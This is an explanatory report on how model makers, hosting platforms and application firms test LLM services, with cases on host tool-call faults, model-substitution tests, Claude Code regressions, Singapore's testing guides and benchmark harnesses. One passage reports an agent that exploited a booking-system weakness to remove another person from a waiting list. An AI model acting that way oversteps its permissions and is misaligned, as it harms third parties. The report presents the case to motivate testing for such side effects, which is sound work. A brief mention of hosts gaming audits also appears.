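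Hosts could also make too many tool calls. On K2 Thinking, a host called Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with Moonshot's 1,958, and had an F1 of 68.1%. These figures imply that it made nearly all of Moonshot's calls and about 1,700 more. NovitaAI's F1 of 72.2% was also below the 73% threshold, but this is weaker evidence of a fault because the sampling error with this many calls is about 1.6 points either way, twice the 0.8-point shortfall.

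Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that competitors run them badly. But outsiders can check much of its work, because it has published half of the test requests and its own responses to them. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a separate implementation, uses those 2,000 requests and the same acceptance line. A good result is also little evidence of stability. DeepInfra's service for K2-0905 had a schema accuracy of 100% in the same month that the outside monitor described earlier detected a change at nearly every check.

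The company later replaced the test with a broader one, introduced in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* alongside the K2.6 model. It has six parts, each aimed at a particular kind of fault. A host must first pass a check that it applies settings such as temperature correctly. Moonshot had found that wrong settings explained a large share of the strange benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking. A five-minute test of reading text in images then checks for gross faults in image handling, and a harder set of images tests how the host prepares them for the model. Long mathematics problems expose quantisation damage and cache bugs that don't show up in short answers. The last two parts cover tool calls and complete programming tasks.

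The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A host can run it for a new model or a new serving program, but probably not for every small configuration change. The five-minute test is more practical for those.

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models so that they can check their systems before release. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, differences between hosts are greatest just after a model's launch, when serving programs still need changes for its new templates and formats. That is also when the most people try the model.

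OpenRouter handles these differences by choosing among hosts. About every five minutes, it scores them on speed, tool-call success and benchmark results, and by default it uses the scores to order the hosts for any request that includes tools. This steers customers away from broken hosts, but it could also move the claims assistant's requests to a host the software firm has never tested. The firm can avoid this by naming the host it wants.

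### How correct weights failed to call tools

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such faults arise. An engineer ran Moonshot's verifier on a copy of K2-0905 served with the program vLLM. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls in this test, and the vLLM copy made 218.

Most of the failures came from the chat template. The string sent to the model should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model continued the text instead of replying. Moonshot's template added the marker only when the serving program set a particular option, but the template's code did not list that option by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only options that the code lists, so it silently dropped this one. The engineer found the cause by building the string outside vLLM and sending it in directly, which eliminated most of the failures.

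The second problem involved messages with no text, which are common in a conversation's history when the model has called a tool. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing an empty item. The template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt, which confused the model.

The third problem was in the parser. Kimi models label each tool call in a fixed format that starts with the word "functions". If the conversation history contained labels in another format, the model sometimes copied that format, and vLLM's parser crashed and discarded a usable call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels before the model sees them, but other hosts did not know they needed to do this.

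After Moonshot corrected the template, the vLLM copy made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Its F1 was 83.6%, close to the 84% that Moonshot's service scores against itself, so the model now called tools at the right times. Most of the 318 invalid calls were to tools that the request had not offered, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation's history. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent. In Moonshot's November results, five other services also had schema accuracies between 72% and 76% on this model, which suggests that they lacked the same safeguard.

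To learn this, the engineer needed a test of tool calls, a trusted service to compare against, and help from the model's maker. A general knowledge benchmark would probably not have revealed any of it in detail.

### Do two services run the same model?

Moonshot's verifier needs a set of tasks designed for one family of models. Statistical tests apply more generally. A tester collects answers from two services and estimates how likely the differences would be if both ran the same model in the same way.

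Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the version that later work builds on. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, several times each. The test then compares the similarity of answers within each group with the similarity between the groups:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

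For example, a trusted copy might answer a prompt with the single word "red" or "blue" half the time each, while the service answers "blue" nine times in ten and "red" otherwise. Two random answers match with probability 0.50 if both come from the trusted copy, 0.82 if both come from the service, and 0.50 if one comes from each. The distance is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32, whereas two identical services would have a distance of zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where both answers have the same token or character.

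With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a range of changes, including quantisation and watermarking, with a median power of 77%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the published weights, some by as much as if the host had substituted another model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Fireworks used semantic caching and Together used quantisation.

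Newer tests need less text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models have characteristic favourites, so the pattern of choices works like a fingerprint. The method uses five such questions with 50 answers each. For each question, it computes a p-value for the difference between the service and a trusted one, then combines the five:

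T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

One very small p-value dominates the average. If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005, which is still strong evidence of a difference. An ordinary average of the five p-values would be 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted model. Once they had collected the trusted answers, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models whose costs they calculated. For those four, audits were correct more than 99.5% of the time on average. But that average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest service, so a false alarm rate of 5% would lower it by 0.3 percentage points.

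Harmless changes to settings are a bigger problem. The researchers kept the right model in place but changed its instructions or sampling settings. After small changes, such as adding a neutral standing instruction, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time but often rejected the other three models. When they asked for answers in a different style or format, the test accepted DeepSeek Flash at most 1% of the time. A rejection therefore cannot show that a host has cheated.

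### Honest hosts and partial substitution

A host could also replace the model on only a fraction of requests, to save money with less risk of discovery. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. It requires the model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models. The tester runs each returned answer through a trusted copy and measures how surprising its tokens are, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each answer gets the score

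z = (total surprise − expected total) / √(total variance)

Honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions, which tend to shift all the scores together. The test removes most of this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, which probably came from another model, and compares that count with the counts from honest configurations.

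The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 services that appeared honest. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also calibrated adapted versions of Gao's test and another earlier method to tolerate the same honest variation, after which neither had any power on short answers.

Substitutes are harder to detect when they closely resemble the original model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test detected it from short answers 33% of the time with one host, rising to 62% with 400 requests. With another host and longer answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. Services that used 4-bit weights also passed almost every time on short answers. But the test flagged one host in at least 79% of audits because the host added its own standing instructions,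 which it had openly documented.

The platform's operator can test the service better than any outsider because it controls the random numbers. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the largest total. If the operator repeats the calculation on a trusted copy with the same random seed, both copies add the same numbers and should nearly always choose the same token. When they differ, the test measures how far the service's token fell below the highest total on the trusted copy, since a tiny gap suggests rounding and a large one suggests a fault.

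*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched between honest copies of a model. Its method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly one long answer. Quantising only the stored calculations took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. It also simulated a sampling bug like Anthropic's, in which the program ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top candidates. The standard version of the test caught this on a small Llama model. On a larger Qwen model, it missed the mildest form of the bug when honest copies ran on different types of processor, because the normal differences between those copies were almost as large as the differences the bug caused.

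| Test | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Repeated answers from a trusted copy and the service | Little power if the host replaces few answers |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted service and about 250 cheap requests | Rejects many harmless changes of settings |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights and about 200 answers | Can miss close relatives and low precision |
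| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights and the random seed | Outsiders can use it only at temperature zero or with the host's help |

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that passing Gao's test does not certify that a host serves the model faithfully, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest host could also recognise the test's questions and send only those to the right model.

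Like the outside monitor, these tests can't show whether different answers are worse. If the claims assistant's platform fails a test, the software firm should ask the operator what differs and run its own questions about cover. The tests can also compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, so they are useful for monitoring it after release.

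## What the application provider tests

If the software firm tells the claims assistant to keep every answer under 50 words, the assistant may leave out the exclusion that decides a claim. Neither the model provider nor the platform's operator can test for this, because the instruction is part of the firm's application. The application also includes the document search, the tools, the default settings and the screen where the policyholder reads the reply.

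The application provider also knows what the product is for and who will use it, which companies earlier in the supply chain usually don't. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists a test of an internal chatbot at the technology group KBTG in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A general benchmark probably wouldn't cover that mixture. Some people will use the claims assistant on a phone while there is water on their floor, so the firm should test it with short, misspelt messages and check that the excess is visible on a small screen.

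### Guidance for application providers and their auditors

Under CCC-02, the Cloud Security Alliance advises application providers to set quality gates, which are conditions a change must meet before it moves towards release. Its examples are similar to the general thresholds for code quality, test coverage and vulnerabilities. Providers should document how they test functions, performance and security, and run regression and smoke tests automatically at every deployment. A smoke test is a quick check that the product works at all, such as asking the claims assistant one question and confirming that it replies. A failed test should stop the release unless someone formally approves an exception.

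The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors also cover the quality of answers. The auditor samples releases, including prompt updates and new model connections as well as major features. For each release, the auditor looks for tests of content quality, fairness, unusual cases and failover (what happens when a component stops working). Product, legal and security staff should have approved the release. The firm should keep a history of every version of its prompts, content filters, interface behaviour and model settings.

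Auditors also check that new features reached users gradually, and that the product can handle slow model responses and resist hidden instructions in documents. For high-risk outputs, they look for human review or a fallback.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained in March and April 2026 that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the application, which also affected two related products. The API and the servers that run the models were not at fault this time.

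One change was to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic had set it to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and some users then waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

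On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to make resuming an idle session cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. After an hour without activity, the application was supposed to drop the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude then seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The altered requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

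The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated code reviewer, which found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with the related code repositories but missed it when using Opus 4.6.

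The last change was a line added to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic launched the model on 16 April, the company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic discovered the harm while investigating the complaints and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

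The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It says users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples. More of its staff will now use the exact public version of Claude Code, and changes that might lower quality will go through a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual release.

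### Removing one instruction at a time

To find the effect of the word limits, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests than before. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

More varied tests help because an instruction may harm only some kinds of task. Anthropic has not said which test revealed the drop. A limit of 25 words between tool calls may do little harm in a task with two steps but more in a task with fifty, where the model's notes help it keep track of its work. If the original tests included few long tasks, their scores would hardly have changed.

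Removing single lines separates effects that a test of the whole prompt adds together. Suppose the other new instructions raise a score by three points and the word limits lower it by three. The new prompt scores the same as the old one, so the team sees no regression. If it takes out only the word limits, the score rises by three points. The method also captures interactions. If A is the effect of the other instructions, B the effect of the word limits and I their interaction, removing the limits from the full prompt measures

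(A + B + I) − A = B + I

A test that added the word limits to the old prompt would measure only B. This matters because Anthropic says that the limits hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. However, removing one line at a time can miss an effect. If two lines both demand short answers, removing either one may change nothing.

Testing each line separately can also raise false alarms. Forty lines and 20 tests give 800 results, and some will show a drop by chance. Anthropic did not publish a margin of error for the 3% drop, though a drop on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one. Withdrawing an instruction is easy, so the company had good reason to act before it was certain. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

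### Collecting cases and expected answers

The software firm can base its test plan for the claims assistant on the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA is a government agency and the parent body of the AI Verify Foundation. The guide reached version 1.0 in January 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies.

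IMDA lists five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts that override an application's safeguards. The firm starts its plan by choosing the ones that matter most for its product, and it sets a pass mark for each before testing. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, ranked inaccurate figures as its main risk. It also tests whether users can trick the system into reporting zero emissions. For the claims assistant, the main risk would be a wrong statement about cover.

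Next, the firm collects real questions from the insurer's chat and telephone records and removes personal details. It adds difficult cases, such as a leak that went on for months or a policyholder who names the wrong type of cover. Some questions should fall just outside the assistant's job, such as a request for news of a neighbour's claim. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. Sets of this size are large enough to find gross faults but too small to detect a three-point drop.

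IMDA estimates that a team needs roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. This is far too low, because the formula used earlier for rare faults gives about 92,000. A team that ran 10,000 random prompts would miss the fault 37% of the time.

Claims handlers then write the expected result for each case, preferably as a list of separate facts. IMDA recommends splitting a long answer into single statements and calculating two scores:

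precision = accurate statements in the answer / all statements in the answer

completeness = accurate statements in the answer / statements in the expected answer

For the burst pipe, a handler might list four facts: the policy covers the floor, it does not cover the pipe, the policyholder pays the first £250, and the insurer needs photographs before any repair. Suppose the assistant replies that the policy covers the floor, that the policyholder pays the first £250, and that payment will arrive within five days. If the assistant made up the last statement, precision is 2/3, or 67%, and completeness is 2/4, or 50%.

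These scores give every statement the same weight, so handlers should also mark the facts that an answer must get right. In an example from AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps may be useless even if it scores well otherwise. The report also notes that faithfulness, a common measure, can mean either that the source supports each statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the policy doesn't mention payment times, only checking for support will catch the invented promise.

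### Testing document search separately

When the assistant gives a wrong answer about cover, either the search missed the right clause or the model misused it. To test the search, a handler records which clause the search should find for each question, and a simple program checks whether that clause is among the results. IMDA suggests focusing first on recall, the share of the needed passages that the search finds, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages.

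Scoring the search and the model separately shows where repairs will help most. Suppose the search finds the right clause for 340 of 400 questions. The assistant answers 323 of those correctly, along with 12 of the other 60, so its overall score is 84%. A model that never misused a clause would add at most 17 correct answers. A perfect search would add about 45, because the assistant, at the same 95% success rate, would answer 57 of the other 60 correctly instead of 12. The firm should therefore repair the search before paying for a better model.

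For the 12 answers that were correct without the right clause, the model may have relied on what home policies usually say, which will produce wrong answers wherever this insurer's terms are unusual. The firm can test for this by removing a clause and asking about it. Without the clause on gradual damage, for example, the claims assistant should reply that it can't confirm cover. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, automates this method by removing one piece of information at a time and checking whether the model still tries to answer.

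The testing firm Softserve examined the intermediate steps of an application at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. Softserve compared the facts the application extracted with a correct list, then applied the medical guideline's decision rules to those facts. Ordinary programs did both checks, which reduced the need for a model grader. The software firm could similarly check the loss and excess that the assistant extracts, then calculate the payout itself.

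### Testing what the tools do

The claims assistant might write "I've reported the damage" without having done so, or report it twice. The firm therefore needs a private copy of the insurer's claims system for its tests. After each conversation, a program checks that the copy contains one new report, under the right policy, and that nothing else has changed.

The final record can be correct even when the assistant has made a mistake along the way. For example, the assistant might open a neighbour's claim by mistake, then find the right one and update it. The database would be correct, but the assistant would have read the neighbour's data. *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) reports that a study called AgenTest found that about 60% of logic bugs in multi-turn agents leave the final database clean. The share in any one product will depend on its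 tools, but such bugs are common enough to test for.

The briefing recommends checking the sequence of tool calls. The test specifies which steps must occur and in what order, but allows other steps between them. An agent can reach the same result in several ways, so a test that required one exact sequence would reject valid work. For the claims assistant, an identity check must come before any change to a claim, and both calls must use the same customer number. A program should compare the numbers, since model graders often miss a mismatch.

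*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a real case of such side effects. An agent in Australia that was booking a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a successful booking could have passed the agent. IMDA launched the Singapore toolkit in October 2026, extending its earlier guide to agents. The toolkit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens and whether it respects its permissions. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists the toolkit's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

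### Testing whole conversations

Policyholders correct themselves, change the subject and resume conversations later. Testing with single questions misses faults that arise over several turns, so testers often have another model simulate the user. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI described typical users with help from the airport's staff, then generated large numbers of prompts for unusual situations.

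The software firm could script test conversations in which one policyholder gives the wrong policy number and corrects it three messages later, another asks to speak to a person, and a third describes the leak, leaves for two hours and returns with "so is it covered?" That pause would test the part of the application where the Claude Code bug went unnoticed. In some conversations, the firm should make the claim lookup fail, to check that the assistant admits the failure and offers another way to get help.

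These tests should use the exact version and default settings that policyholders will get. Simulated users may be clearer and more patient than real ones, so the firm should watch a few people report damage on their own phones.

### Practice in Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation's pilot shows how closely companies follow a plan like this. Between February and May 2025, it paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and included banks, hospitals and insurers. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, some only by a limited group, so much of this testing came after release.

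Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens of thousands or more. Testers rarely relied on public benchmarks except to check for unsafe content. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and four lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application. Testers most commonly used human reviewers and model graders to judge answers, and many teams had people check the model graders.

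The pilot is good evidence of how companies test, but not of how many faults the tests found or whether the applications improved, because the foundation and IMDA did not ask for the test results. The foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme in July 2025, and by May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications.

### Whether a small firm can afford it

Judging by the pilot, a first round of tests seems manageable even for a small software firm that has no testing department and can't pay for one. Many projects took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and computing costs do not appear to have been significant. However, a few projects needed hundreds of hours, and several participants were large organisations, such as Standard Chartered bank. The figures also don't include repeating the tests for each release.

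Free tools reduce the technical work. Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation (unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name), runs tests from IMDA's guide. According to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects the application, selects a test and a number of prompts, and receives a grade from A to E. The foundation also offers limited funding for specialist testers through its permanent programme. CREX had guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte, so its experience doesn't show what a start-up can do alone.

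No shared tool contains the right answers about this insurer's policies. If a claims handler needs five minutes to write each expected result, 1,000 cases take about 83 hours, but the firm can reuse most of the cases for every later release. It can also start with 200 cases about the costliest mistakes. IMDA suggests that firms short of money run the full set once and repeat only a targeted part, such as the questions with borderline answers.

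The objection is stronger against frequent, large-scale testing. A firm that can't afford to test a function properly can leave it out of the product. The claims assistant, for example, could explain cover and take damage reports but pass every question about payouts to a person.

### The customer's acceptance test

The insurer should run its own test before policyholders get the assistant. The software firm has been improving the product against its own questions, so its scores may overstate how well the assistant performs. The insurer could set aside 100 closed claims whose outcome depended on an exclusion and not share them with the firm. Its claims handlers would then mark a mix of replies from the assistant and from colleagues, without knowing who wrote each one. The marks would show whether the assistant does at least as well as the staff, which is one of the comparisons IMDA suggests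 for setting a pass mark.

Some mistakes need a stricter rule than an average pass rate. Litmus, GovTech's testing service for Singapore's public agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but even one harmful piece of specialised advice requires investigation. The insurer could similarly reject the assistant if it promises payment for even one excluded loss. An assistant that makes this mistake in 3% of such cases would still pass all 100 about one time in 20.

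The insurer can also check arrangements that the software firm sees only in part. The insurer's staff should confirm that the searchable documents are the current editions, and that the call centre receives the conversation when the assistant transfers a policyholder.

An outside testing firm can help, and the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five in October 2026. But its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that an assessment covers a system only as it was when it was assessed, and leaves out risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

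The insurer has to decide again whether to accept the software each time it is updated. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditors check that customers receive notice of changes to AI features and can reject, defer or disable them. Deferring an update would give the insurer time to run its 100 cases on the new version, if the software firm can keep the old version and its underlying model running.

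## How responsibility for testing is divided

When the claims assistant gives a policyholder a wrong answer, the fault may lie with any of several companies, or with two of them together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no company in an AI supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. Users know best what they need from it, but may never hear of limitations that companies earlier in the chain have found. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends assigning responsibilities before deployment instead of working them out after an incident. It proposes a matrix that names an owner for each job, such as validation, approval, operation and incident response.

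Three principles can help fill in such a matrix. Whoever controls a part should test it, whoever can run a test once for everybody should run it, and whoever offers the product to users should be responsible for the whole product. Most writing on these principles is about who is liable for harm, but the arguments also apply to testing, because a company that will pay for a fault has a reason to look for it.

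### Whoever controls a part tests it

The company that controls a part of an AI service should be the one to test it. A test is useful only if somebody can act on the result, which usually means finding the cause and changing the faulty part, and only that company can do both. When Claude's servers gave degraded answers in 2025, users could report stray Thai characters, but only Anthropic's engineers could compare the servers and replace the sampling code.

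*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defends this principle for liability. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers up to the records of what the system did, and holds the company that controls each layer responsible for that layer's failures. On this view, the software firm is not responsible for layers it cannot control merely because a contract names it as owner of the finished assistant.

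Some faults, however, arise from how the parts work together. For example, Kimi-K2 failed to call tools when run on vLLM because Moonshot's template and vLLM handled one option differently. Each side could have tested its own part and found nothing wrong, and either could have fixed the fault. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites two studies from 2023 that help explain why companies miss such faults. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company can see little of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. Widder and Nafus show that guidelines for responsible AI often assume one central controller, which does not match engineers' actual roles.

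A defender of the principle can reply that whoever decides to run a particular model on a particular serving program also controls the combination and should test it. This reply works well for a platform operator that hosts an open-weight model. It works less well for the software firm, which chose the platform but cannot see its router or cache.

### Whoever can test once for everybody should

Suppose N customers need to know the same thing, such as whether a new model still calls tools correctly. If a test costs c and every customer runs it, the total cost is N × c. If the supplier runs it once and each customer spends r on reading and spot-checking the result, the total is

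c + N × r

If the provider runs a 50-hour test once and each of its 1,000 customers spends two hours checking, the total is 2,050 hours, compared with 50,000 if every customer ran the full test. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a related argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which favoured placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply.

Sharing a test saves work only if the result holds for every customer. A model that calls tools correctly with its maker's instructions may not do so with the software firm's. Mistakes in a shared test also affect everyone who relies on it, as happened with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A supplier also has a commercial reason to prefer tests that its product passes.

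These are reasons not to rely on the supplier's score alone, but the supplier can still run the test. It can publish its settings and enough of the questions for customers to repeat part of the test, as Moonshot did with half of its requests. Customers can then spend most of their effort on whatever is different about their own use.

### Whoever puts the product before users answers for the whole

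A customer has no way to tell whether a chat template or a document search caused a wrong answer. The company behind the product chose the parts, knows what the product is for and can delay its release. If that company is responsible for the whole product, the customer has one place to complain, and the company can then pursue claims against its suppliers.

*AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) suggests that the American legal doctrine of chain-of-distribution liability could be useful for AI. The doctrine generally allows someone injured by a defective product to claim against any company that made or sold it, without first working out which one introduced the defect.

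The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also gives injured people more than one company to claim against. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. It also extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so a policyholder who lost money through wrong advice about cover would need another legal basis.

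A small software firm can test what the assistant does and leave out any function it cannot make reliable, though it may object to answering for a model it cannot inspect, made by a company it cannot afford to sue. How the companies share the cost of a failure is a separate question. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from the US law on cleaning up polluted sites, where each contributor owes its share unless it can show otherwise. Such a rule would give every supplier a reason to keep dated test records.

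The three principles then conflict less than they seem to. The company that controls a part tests that part, and suppliers share the results that many customers need. The software firm tests the complete assistant, because parts that work well individually can still fail when combined.

### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

Suppose the model, the platform and the application each work properly on 98% of requests, and a failure in any of them spoils the answer. If their failures are independent, the share of good answers is

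0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94

If an assistant has three layers that each work 98% of the time and fail independently, each layer passes a 95% release standard, but the assistant as a whole works only about 94% of the time and fails it. Each layer would need to work 98.3% of the time for the assistant to reach 95%. Tool calls lower the success rate further because each call sends the prompt through the layers again. If a task takes five passes, the chance that nothing fails is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

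Whether the layers fail independently matters little in this example. As long as each layer works 98% of the time inside the finished service, between 94% and 98% of the answers from a single pass will be good. The share is 94% if no two layers ever fail on the same request, and 98% if all three always fail on the same requests.

The greater danger is that the 98% no longer holds when the parts are combined. Let M, S and A mean that the model, the serving platform and the application work properly. Then

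P(good answer) = P(M) × P(S given M) × P(A given M and S)

The operator tests the platform with its own set of models and requests, so its results may differ from how often the platform works with this model and the firm's prompts. For example, the vLLM copy of Kimi-K2 had the correct weights, but most tool calls failed at first.

Interactions can also improve the result. If the application retries failed requests and recovers from three quarters of the failures in the other two layers, those failures fall from about 4% of requests to 1%, and the overall success rate rises to about 97%. But the application can retry only when it recognises a failure, and a fluent answer that ignores an exclusion is harder to recognise than a lookup that returns an error.

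The software firm therefore has to test the complete assistant directly. If a test fails, the firm can replace one part at a time to find the cause. For example, it can save the exact prompt and send it 20 times through the platform and 20 times to the model maker's own service. If only the platform's answers are wrong, the platform is probably at fault. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies them in a similar way. Its coders name the component that failed or that the harm acted through before they identify the supplier. When replacing either of two parts fixes the fault, as with Moonshot's template and vLLM, the cause is the combination, and the repair may come from whichever company can change its part sooner.

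### One model with two very different scores

A published score also depends on both the model and the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize organisation, is a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one harness and 70.3% in another, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses with results from the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

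| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the standard harness and 0.6 points in the adapter. A tester who measured this effect in one harness would have predicted it badly in the other. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

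Both harnesses gave the model the same games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced low scores by an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 also deleted earlier reasoning, and the model seemed forgetful in that case too.

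The harness can change which model scores higher. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, but Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness.

The company that writes the harness may not be the one that trains the model. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16% in the table, but Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-weight model, much of which was pruned or stored at three-bit precision to run on limited hardware. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, serving and training rather than to any single component.

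When OpenAI criticised ARC Prize's standard harness, ARC Prize argued that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. OpenAI prefers tests that use the same settings as its own products. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get if they follow its advice. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both.

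Neither score is a forecast of the results the software firm will get. If its platform discards the model's reasoning between tool calls, the firm will not have the setup that produced the 100% score. Model providers should therefore report the harness along with the score, and the software firm should check which of the harness settings its platform supports.

### What the model provider reports to the application provider

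The matrix describes a document that could contain this information, the Model Delta Report. Control CCC-01 covers policies for managing changes, including changes to assets that an organisation uses but does not own. In its guidance on this control, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to document each change formally, for example in a Model Delta Report, which summarises how performance, bias measures and feature importance have changed since the previous version. The application provider must review this documentation before deployment. It then validates the new model through a gradual rollout, such as an A/B test, and keeps the results with the record of the change.

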